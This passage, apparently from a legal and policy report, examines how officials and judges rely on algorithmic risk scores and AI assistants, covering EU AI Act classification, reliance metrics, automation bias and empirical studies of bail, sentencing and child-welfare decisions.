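| Law enforcement | Estimating whether someone will become a victim, offend or reoffend; lie detection; judging the reliability of evidence; profiling during investigations | Crime maps that do not profile individuals; gunshot detectors |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detection; assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum, visa or residence applications; identifying people | Checking whether a travel document is genuine |
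| Justice | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts | Removing names from published judgments |
| Public benefits | Assessing eligibility for essential benefits; granting or withdrawing them | Showing a caseworker the relevant legal provisions |

A separate entry on biometrics covers remote identification of people by their faces. A system like VioGén would come under the entry on potential victims, if it is an AI system at all.

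According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. The benefits office in the example therefore could not avoid the Act by making its officials depart from the score more often. The provider has to classify the system before anyone uses it, and so before anyone can measure how often officials agree with the score.

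This is an advantage over Article 22, since the duties apply before the system has harmed anyone. But the list is exhaustive, and a tool that is not on it can still do serious harm. Software that drafts witness statements, like Hertfordshire's ADA, does not clearly match any entry if it only writes up what the witness said. Nor does a general chatbot that an officer uses to look up a football club's past matches.

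### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Even when a system's purpose is on the list, the provider can exempt it under Article 6(3) if it meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human review, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The reasoning is that such a system does not normally materially affect the outcome of a decision. The provider judges for itself whether a condition applies, but the European Commission says the conditions must be read narrowly.

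The draft gives two examples of exempt software from probation work. One checks whether an officer has filled in every field of a risk assessment form, or flags dates that do not match. The other collects and sorts someone's convictions and earlier reports into a case file. But software that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task, because the label can affect what the official reads. A specific recommendation or evaluation of a case is never merely preparatory.

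A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, even if it meets one of the four conditions. This excludes nearly every individual risk score from the exemption, since predicting what someone will do is a standard example of profiling. Providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that each look harmless. Parts that together influence individual decisions in a listed use count as one system.

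The draft's test for a preparatory task is weak because it treats the task's role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision" as decisive. In the West Midlands case, distance from the decision did not prevent harm. The probation software that assembles case files could do similar damage if it left out an important report and the officer never looked for it. The Act's explanatory text has a better criterion, that the output should pose very little risk to the assessment that follows. Applying it properly would require checking whether anyone later compares the output with the original records.

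The guidelines are still provisional. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the target for a final version is the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*. Even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's volume on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

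### When the rules take effect

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III, including law enforcement, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the same date for migration and essential services. The Omnibus itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for changing the Act.

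Public authorities can have even longer to bring systems they already use into line with the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Dutch inspectorate expects these rules to apply to OxRec only from 2030. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so for several years it will be more useful than the AI Act to someone challenging an existing benefits score.

### Is a statistical score an AI system?

The AI Act applies to OxRec only if OxRec is an AI system, and Dutch experts disagree about whether it is one. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A system that stops learning once it is in use, as OxRec does, can still qualify.

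OxRec's developers used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s that was first used to estimate how long patients would survive. In its standard form, the model is

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k}$$

Here $h(t \mid x)$ is the rate at which people with characteristics $x$ reoffend at time $t$, among those who have not already done so. The baseline rate is $h_0(t)$, and each characteristic, such as age or number of convictions, has a weight $\beta$. A weight of 0.7 on a yes-or-no characteristic roughly doubles the rate. Researchers choose the characteristics, and the method finds the weights that best fit the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners.

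The inspectorate, which had found OxRec's software to be faulty, considers the tool supervised machine learning because its model learned from past cases with known outcomes. It therefore classified OxRec as a high-risk AI system. It concluded that three tools for assessing male sex offenders were not high-risk AI systems, because people had devised their scoring rules.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find the reasoning about OxRec persuasive at first sight but the outcome less certain than the inspectorate suggests. In Cox regression, humans fix the structure of the model and the algorithm only estimates the weights, whereas a neural network can learn from the data that, say, young defendants with many convictions form a distinct group. Requiring this ability before calling something AI would exclude naive Bayes, a common method in spam filters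 that also only estimates weights, though computer scientists generally call it machine learning. What a method is called seems to depend partly on who is using it.

They also doubt the distinction between OxRec and the other three tools. The Act excludes systems that carry out rules set entirely by humans, but this exclusion seems meant for simple software such as a database filter. The three tools also rest on statistical research. The PSA's points table would raise the same problem if a European court adopted it.

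Bijlsma and colleagues leave the choice between a broad and a narrow definition to the CJEU, because both have drawbacks. A broad definition could turn the AI Act into a law on statistics, affecting everyday methods in education, finance and medicine. A narrow one could exclude scores that influence whether someone goes to prison, although the Act specifically lists such scores as high-risk.

The broad reading of the definition seems better for legal systems. The high-risk duties apply only to listed uses, so most ordinary statistics would fall outside them even under a broad definition. Some everyday uses that worry Bijlsma and colleagues, such as ranking job applicants and scoring borrowers, are listed because legislators wanted to regulate them. A defendant is also no better off if a committee chose the tool's weights.

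Even a broad definition leaves a gap, because some risk tools also exist as paper forms. A probation worker who adds the points by hand is not using a machine-based system, although the judge may receive the same score.

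## What reliance is and how to measure it

Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score can count as a decision if the people who receive it rely on it strongly enough, but the judgment includes no method for measuring that reliance.

*Reliance* is the degree to which an AI tool's output changes what a practitioner does, compared with what they would have done without it. This is difficult to measure because the same practitioner can't decide the same case for the first time both with and without the tool. Researchers have to estimate the decision they couldn't observe, and their results depend a good deal on how they estimate it.

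Reliance is different from trust and agreement, which are easier to observe. Trust is an attitude, which a questionnaire can measure. A probation worker may distrust a score and follow it anyway, because departing from it means writing a page of reasons. Conversely, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that a child-welfare worker may trust a tool's estimate of risk and still decide against an investigation, for example because the agency has just completed one. Agreement may mean only that the official and the tool reached the same result independently, as in the benefits office example.

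Over-reliance means following a wrong AI output when one would have judged correctly alone, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct output in favour of one's own wrong judgment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, defines over-reliance more broadly, as any acceptance of an incorrect recommendation, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. The narrower definition is more useful for tracing harm because it includes only the cases in which the tool turned a right decision into a wrong one.

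### Ten switches in a hundred cases

Suppose an official approves or rejects 100 applications and would agree with the tool in 80 of them without seeing its output. After seeing the output, the official switches to the tool's answer in 10 of the other 20. Agreement is now 90%, and the output has changed 10% of all the decisions, but 50% of those where the official would have disagreed with the tool.

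The same behaviour can look like indifference or heavy reliance, depending on whether changed predictions are reported as a percentage of all cases or only of those where the person and the algorithm disagreed. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, an effect Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as modest. It may have been, but 7% of all cases could be a large share of the disagreements.

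Whether the official relies on the tool too much depends on which of them was right when they disagreed. Suppose the tool was right in 12 of the 20 disagreements and the official in the other 8. The official switched to the tool's answer in 6 of the 12 and 4 of the 8, which is half the time whether the tool was right or wrong. The 4 switches to a wrong answer are over-reliance, and the 6 cases in which the official kept a wrong answer are under-reliance.

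The official still does better with the tool, getting 10 of the 20 disputed cases right (6 good switches and 4 cases where they rightly kept their own answer) instead of the 8 they would have got alone. Tossing a coin in every disagreement would also give 10 on average, and always following the tool would give 12. The improvement comes entirely from the tool being right more often than the official. If an evaluation reported only accuracy, the tool would look like a success, and readers would not learn that the official cannot tell good advice from bad.

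Showing this requires two rates, how often people adopt right advice when they would otherwise have been wrong and how often they adopt wrong advice when they would otherwise have been right. The more the first rate exceeds the second, the better people are at telling right advice from wrong. The 80 cases of agreement don't count toward either rate, although the official and the tool may both be wrong in some of them, and seeing the tool agree may make the official less likely to recheck their decision.

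### Estimating the missing decision

Researchers can estimate what people would have done without a tool by showing the same cases to a second group that never sees its output. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, did this with 554 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real US defendants whom courts had released before trial. They estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again, and earned more for better estimates. A randomly chosen group also saw predictions from a risk model that Green and Chen had built to perform about as well as the tools used in US courts.

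For each defendant, they calculated the influence of the score as

$$I = \frac{t - c}{r - c}$$

where $r$ is the model's prediction, $t$ is the average estimate of the people who saw it, and $c$ is the average estimate of those who did not. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the model puts it at 50%, and people who see the score say 42%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that they ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. The formula breaks down when $r$ and $c$ are almost equal, so Green and Chen left out 112 of the 500 defendants. This is the problem of agreement again, since the score cannot visibly move people who already share its view.

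The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgment. On accuracy alone, they should have given it more. Their false positive rate fell from 17.7% without the score to 14.8% with it, but the model's own rate was 10.1%. More confident participants made worse predictions, and participants' ratings of the model were unrelated to how well it had done on the defendants they saw. They had a fair idea, however, of how much it had influenced them.

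A larger experiment by Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether presenting the score differently would help. In it, 1,156 participants judged defendants and 732 judged loan applicants. Some saw the plain score, and others found it already filled in as their answer. A third group gave their own estimate before seeing the score, a fourth got an explanation of the score, and a fifth learned the real outcome after each case. Explanations for loans were the only one of the ten combinations of presentation and subject in which people relied more on the score when it was more accurate. In three others, they relied on it less when it was more accurate.

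The test was close to impossible, so this is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that people will catch a tool's mistakes. If the model gives a defendant a 20% risk and the defendant then misses court, the analysis counts this as a poor prediction. But it may have been a good one, as with VioGén's "medium" score for Lina, and nobody could have told from the profile how the case would turn out. Participants also had little information that the model lacked, because the profiles of defendants added only race and gender to the five facts it used. A judge with a case file and a defendant in the room has more information, and usually more time than the 12 minutes that the typical participant in the first experiment spent on the whole task.

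Reliance can also be measured by comparing each person's first answer with their final one, as with the group that answered before seeing the score. An agency could do the same by having caseworkers record a provisional view before seeing the score. But earlier use of a tool can affect first answers too. Participants in this group made better first predictions about defendants than people who never saw any scores (0.772 against 0.750, where 1 is perfect), apparently because they had learned from the scores on earlier cases. After a year with a tool, much of a caseworker's own view may already come from it, and comparing first and final answers would miss that part of the reliance.

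### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it, or to miss what the system did not flag. It produces errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) mentions a Turkish enforcement office that preferred an AI model's calculation of rent to undisputed documents. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A Spanish police officer would make this error if they heard a woman describe an escalating threat but asked nothing further after seeing a "low" score from VioGén.

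Either counts as automation bias only if the practitioner had contrary information they could have used. An officer who follows a wrong score when nothing in the file or the interview contradicts it has made a mistake, but not because of a bias.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task affects which tendency prevails. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, such as reading cockpit warnings or medical images, where there is a fact to discover. They have mostly found aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, where any method will often be wrong. If that pattern holds in law, people should be more prone to automation bias when they use face matching than when they use a score for pretrial release.

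*Selective adherence* means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. In one pair of experiments, participants evaluated teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, which varied the teachers' ethnic background, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm.

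The researchers concluded that there was no automation bias, but their comparison rules out only greater deference to machines than to people. Participants could still have followed both kinds of advice too readily. When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence either. However, that study took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in the Netherlands' childcare benefits system, which had involved an algorithm, so officials may have been unusually alert to the danger. The result therefore doesn't settle whether officials share the bias.

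Green and Chen found a related pattern in their first experiment. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups. The model did not use race, so the difference arose in how people used its predictions. People also tended to raise their estimates above the score for defendants with many previous arrests and convictions, although the model already accounted for these. None of these differences can be seen in the average influence of 0.61, which is a good reason to measure reliance separately for each group, and separately for scores above and below people's unaided estimates.

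### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best natural test of whether practitioners resist wrong outputs comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The system labels a case a "mandatory" investigation if the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, but a worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

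A fault in the system made some database queries return zeros instead of the true values, so some families got the wrong score. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with workers' decisions, which let them study the effects of errors that nobody could ethically have introduced as an experiment. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including the period before the tool was in use.

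The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports before and after its introduction, but the share they investigated among cases that should have had the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. But they did not follow it blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and only around 30% of the rest. The home visits suggest that they chose well. More than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

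They were less successful with scores that were too high. The top band was the only one in which they were clearly less likely to investigate a family whose score the fault had inflated. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake.

That 57% is an agreement rate, so it doesn't by itself show over-reliance. Some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons outside the score, and nobody knows how many the workers would have investigated without the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault for the earlier period, so there are no matching decisions from before the tool to compare with.

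The good result has a second possible interpretation. Workers investigated the cases that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed. They may have noticed that certain scores looked wrong, or they may have decided those cases from the call and the records and paid little attention to the score. A child at risk is equally well off either way, but an agency that expects its staff to report a malfunctioning tool needs them to notice the malfunction. These workers seem to have compensated for the fault without identifying it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have discovered it if the tool had displayed its inputs.

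The hotline workers did much better than Green and Chen's participants because they had heard the call and could open the same records that the faulty queries had misread. This made the errors detectable, unlike a sensible forecast that turns out wrong. The workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived. Someone hired afterwards might never get into the habit of reading the records first, and the study cannot show whether newer staff would do as well.

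### Experiments with language models

Language models give advice as text, often with reasons and references, so findings about numerical scores may not apply to them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues reported on an assistant they had designed with court attorneys and judges. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and US courts review millions of them each year. The assistant checks a case against the legal requirements and gives recommendations with citations. For the requirements that involve the most searching through documents, it reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%, compared with people working unaided.

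These are large gains in a real legal task, though they are the upper end of the results. They are also gains in overall accuracy, which improved even for the official in the switching example, so they do not show how well people resist a wrong recommendation.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested reliance by planting errors in the help they gave participants. The 450 participants were members of the public using an imitation social media site, and had to say which provision of German criminal law a post violated. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. Each assisted participant got correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on another.

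When the help was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion, and their mistakes were legally closer to the right answer. The advantage was clearest when the planted error was plausible, such as a neighbouring offence or one too broad. People worked faster with the single suggestion when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons they wrote for their reports and could make them worse.

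The clearest measurements of the two rates come from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers, each once with a language model and once without. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. The table compares the physicians with the official in the switching example.

| | Adopted right advice when wrong alone | Adopted wrong advice when right alone | Gap |
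|---|---|---|---|
| Official in the example | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Physicians, all advice | 64% | 35% | 29 points |
| Physicians, advice with a supporting citation | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| Physicians, advice without one | 34% | 8% | 26 points |

The physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, which Green and Chen's participants mostly could not. But when the model contradicted them, the physicians still gave up a right answer for a wrong one about a third of the time, with a wide margin of error (roughly a fifth to a half). When the model provided citations, they accepted far more of its advice, both right and wrong, and the gap between how often they accepted each shrank. The citations may not explain the whole change, because the questions on which the model had a supporting citation may have differed from the others.

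Together with Allegheny, this suggests that people resist wrong advice better when they have their own expertise and evidence. It doesn't give a rate for courts or police forces. Calculating either rate requires a known right answer, which exists for a medical question in an experiment but not for the length of a prison sentence. The field studies of judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review show no sign of over-reliance, but they cover risk scores, which are much easier to disregard than a well-written paragraph with references.

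### What makes people rely more or less

Time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance, according to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. Much of the work on automation bias comes from aviation, medicine and industrial control rooms, so for legal work this is a reasonable expectation more than a finding. It is consistent with the case of the Spanish police officers who were each responsible for more than 100 victims. But a busy judge can also save time by ignoring the score, so heavy workloads need not make everyone rely on it more.

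Accountability can reduce or increase reliance on a tool. The same summary includes evidence that people show less automation bias when they must answer to others for their decisions. However, agencies often ask for a justification only when someone departs from the tool, which makes it easier to agree. In Allegheny, for example, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case but not to investigate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such a barrier to raise the number of investigations, but workers still closed about a third of the labelled cases despite this barrier. The study cannot separate the barrier's effect from that of the score.

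There is less evidence on confident wording. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave a wrong verdict with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Lawyers would be unwise to treat a chatbot's confidence as a sign of accuracy, but these error rates don't show whether they do.

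The evidence for ease of checking is stronger but mixed. The Allegheny workers probably did well mainly because they could compare a score with the underlying records. Yet explanations did not make people more accurate in Green and Chen's second experiment. The physicians also accepted more wrong advice when it came with a citation, which makes advice easier to check but also makes it look as if someone has already checked it.

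The difference may come from how much work checking takes. A court clerk who wants to know whether a defendant received the papers can open the cited page and see. A physician with a citation to a medical article has to read it and decide whether it applies to the patient, and an explanation of a risk score often contains nothing the reader can look up. None of these experiments tested this possibility directly. An agency could start by recording how often its staff open the source before they accept an answer, and whether they do so less often over time.

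## How judges use risk scores

Most field studies have found that judges often disregard risk scores, despite a common worry that judges will defer to them. In Kentucky, however, judges changed their decisions considerably when the state added a recommendation to a score they were already seeing. Whether judges rely too much on such advice depends on whether the advice is wrong, which is much harder to establish than whether they followed it.

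### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and the judge got a printout only if the number was even. The printout showed the defendant's scores, the criminal history behind them, and the recommendation based on them under local policy. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

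The analysis covers 1,891 defendants from the trial's first year, and Imai and colleagues call the data preliminary. The judge could release a defendant on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Smaller cash bond | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
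| Larger cash bond (over $1,000) | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
| Missed a court date | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New criminal activity | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent criminal activity | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

On average, the printout made almost no difference to judges' decisions. But the average could stay the same even if decisions about individual defendants got better or worse, so Imai and colleagues also grouped defendants by whether they would offend under each decision. "Safe" defendants would not offend whether or not the judge detained them, "preventable" ones would offend only if released, and "risky" ones would offend either way. A useful tool should make the judge stricter with preventable defendants and more lenient with safe ones.

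Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because the judge makes only one decision in each case. The researchers estimated it from age, criminal record and other data, and tested how much the results would change if the judge had known something important that the researchers did not. They found little sign that the PSA improved the judge's decisions. They found hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

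Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and also found no significant improvement. They saw no sign that the judge knew when to depart from the PSA's recommendation.

When the judge had the PSA, the decision matched its recommendation 70% of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Most of this agreement would probably have occurred anyway, since the judge's decisions were nearly the same without the PSA.

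It is unclear how many judges took part in the trial. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, report only one, while the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refers to court commissioners in the plural. If there was only one, the trial measures that judge's habits fairly precisely but provides very little information about how other judges use risk scores.

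### A new recommendation for an old score

A risk tool's prediction is an estimate, for example that a defendant has a moderate chance of missing court. A recommendation is advice to the judge about how to act on that estimate. The same prediction can lead to many different recommendations, depending on how much risk someone decides is acceptable. Dane County introduced predictions and recommendations together, so its trial could not show which of them judges respond to.

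Kentucky introduced risk predictions and recommendations at different times. Judges there already received the predictions when, in June 2011, a reform added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. High-risk cases got no recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) reasoned that if judges used the algorithm only to predict behaviour, the reform should not have affected their decisions, because the predictions stayed the same.

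Albright compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases over the same period. The recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. Albright also compared only the cases just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Judges had already treated the two groups differently before the reform, so Albright subtracted the old gap from the new one. The increase was again about 50%, though another version of the paper gives 30–40%.

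Albright favours the explanation that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can expect public anger, but can share the blame with the legislature if the decision followed an official recommendation. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because judges may instead have felt that they ought to do what the legislature wanted. In either case, a recommendation from a software company might have much less influence than one backed by the legislature.

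Two differences could help explain the contrast with Dane County. Kentucky's recommendations all favoured leniency, whereas some of Dane County's favoured leniency and others favoured harsher conditions, so the effects there could have cancelled out. Kentucky's judges also had more room to become lenient. If the rise of 10 to 15 percentage points was an increase of about 50%, they had previously waived money bail in only 20–30% of these cases, while three quarters of Dane County's defendants got a signature bond even without the PSA.

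In Kentucky, white defendants benefited more from the recommendation based on risk scores than Black defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The recommendation was the same for everyone with the same score, but it widened a racial gap because judges were free to ignore it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac studied its use in felony cases. According to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), they found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time.

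A judge who departs from a risk score is not necessarily making a mistake. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a defendant's risk score. But a sentencing judge may also consider how much a defendant is to blame, and many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. The judge may therefore give the 19-year-old a short sentence while agreeing completely with the prediction.

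Other departures are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Virginia gave Black offenders longer sentences relative to the algorithm's advice, and suggest bias may be the reason. Judges were also more lenient with people who were married or had jobs. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* does not explain why judges came to use the scores less. Judges may have learned that the scores added little to what they knew, or the novelty may have worn off.

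### Resistance and close calls

Researchers have also interviewed judges about risk tools. Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) is about judges' resistance to one such tool. Albright cites it among studies that found a gap between how people were expected to use algorithms and how they actually used them. Sino Esthappan's interviews suggest instead that judges use risk scores selectively, relying on them in some cases and disregarding them in others.

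A Dane County hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin shows what selective use can look like. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond for a man accused of attacking his fiancée, while the public defender asked for a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond.

If judges use the score mainly to settle close cases, it will have little effect on the average outcomes in a study, but it may determine whether a particular defendant is released. Selective use can also make a score look more influential than it is. If a judge mentions the score only when it supports a decision already made, it will match the decision in every case where the record mentions it.

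### Are judges right to override?

A judge who often rejects a risk score may be correcting its mistakes or adding new ones. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to find out which, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation on whether to release.

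The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of its recommendations to release. The algorithm still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

Counting overrides does not show whether they were wise. A lenient judge may agree with the algorithm about who is risky and simply accept more risk. To set this difference aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. The algorithm, limited to the same number, would release the 80 with the lowest scores. The measure is

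$$\Delta M = M_{\text{judge}} - M_{\text{algorithm}}$$

where each $M$ is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. If the judge released the same 80 people as the algorithm, $\Delta M$ would be zero. If the judge detained some of them and released people with higher scores instead, $\Delta M$ would be negative only if the judge had spotted something the algorithm missed.

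The judge may have jailed some of the 80 people the algorithm would release, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used differences between judges, whose cases were assigned more or less at random once the researchers accounted for shift times.

1. They took all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off, such as everyone the algorithm recommended releasing.
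2. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. They plotted the judges on a graph, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's value there estimates what would have happened if a judge had released the whole group.
4. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%.
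5. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, allowing for the role of chance in the judges' results.

The third step gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the people the algorithm recommended releasing, who made up just over 80% of all defendants. If a hypothetical judge released the same share of defendants and 17% of those released committed misconduct, $\Delta M$ would be 3.2 percentage points.

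Extending the line is the most questionable step, but the line does not have to go far because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The main result barely changed when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everyone else.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better, but the standard error is about six points, so their share could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. Angelova and colleagues also give the 90% figure in the version they published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

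An estimated 69% of judges did worse than someone releasing defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain. Releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, as would random selection on average. The defendants whom judges actually released had a rate of 15.9%.

Releasing everyone would lower the rate of missed court dates and new arrests per released person, but it would raise the total. Judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 people arrested went on to miss court or be arrested again. If they had released everyone, about 15 would have.

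### The judges who did better

The more successful judges and the less successful ones overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The more successful judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm did not have. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct well. They also became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

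In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, though this estimate is imprecise. Experience, gender and political affiliation made no significant difference.

A judge's results in the first half of the cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges are not just luck. But the estimates are too rough to tell which individual judges are good or bad, and counting overrides would not show this either.

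### What the misconduct rate leaves out

Every judge in the study had access to the algorithm, so the 2.4 points measure the harm done by overrides, not whether the tool improved bail decisions. A judge who did worse than the algorithm might have done even worse without it.

The comparison also takes each judge's release rate as given. A judge who releases 70% of defendants and one who releases 95% could both match the algorithm exactly, although the stricter judge jails six times as many people. People who are detained can lose a job or a home, as Jalil Richardson did. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would save about $2.8 million a year by reducing misconduct, while releasing everyone would bring in about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers deliberately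 used low estimates for the cost of crime and the larger figure does not deduct the harm from additional offences. Still, the figures suggest that how many people judges detain matters more than which people they detain.

The misconduct rate also does not measure whether the defendant got a fair hearing. The judges usually made their decisions from the risk report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, almost always without a prosecutor, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes. Unsurprisingly, judges who learned so little beyond the report could rarely improve on it. Judges who hear a proper argument from the defence might do better, although the Dane County judge, who sometimes heard one, also showed no clear skill at overriding the report.

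A concern for racial fairness does not explain why some judges were less accurate than others. Angelova and colleagues found that about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer by this measure.

The method suits this city because its law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. It would not work for sentencing in Virginia, because it would count a judge's leniency towards a 19-year-old as a prediction error.

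### Do judges rely on scores too much?

In a March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They say that the declining use of scores in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. They also point out that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

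The review probably understates the effects of risk scores. It omits Albright's study, in which judges responded strongly to the scores. It also describes as small the reduction in incarceration found by a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies. The odds ratio was 0.63, which means that a court that had been jailing 40% of defendants would jail about 30%. However, more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, so they are not good evidence of a large effect either.

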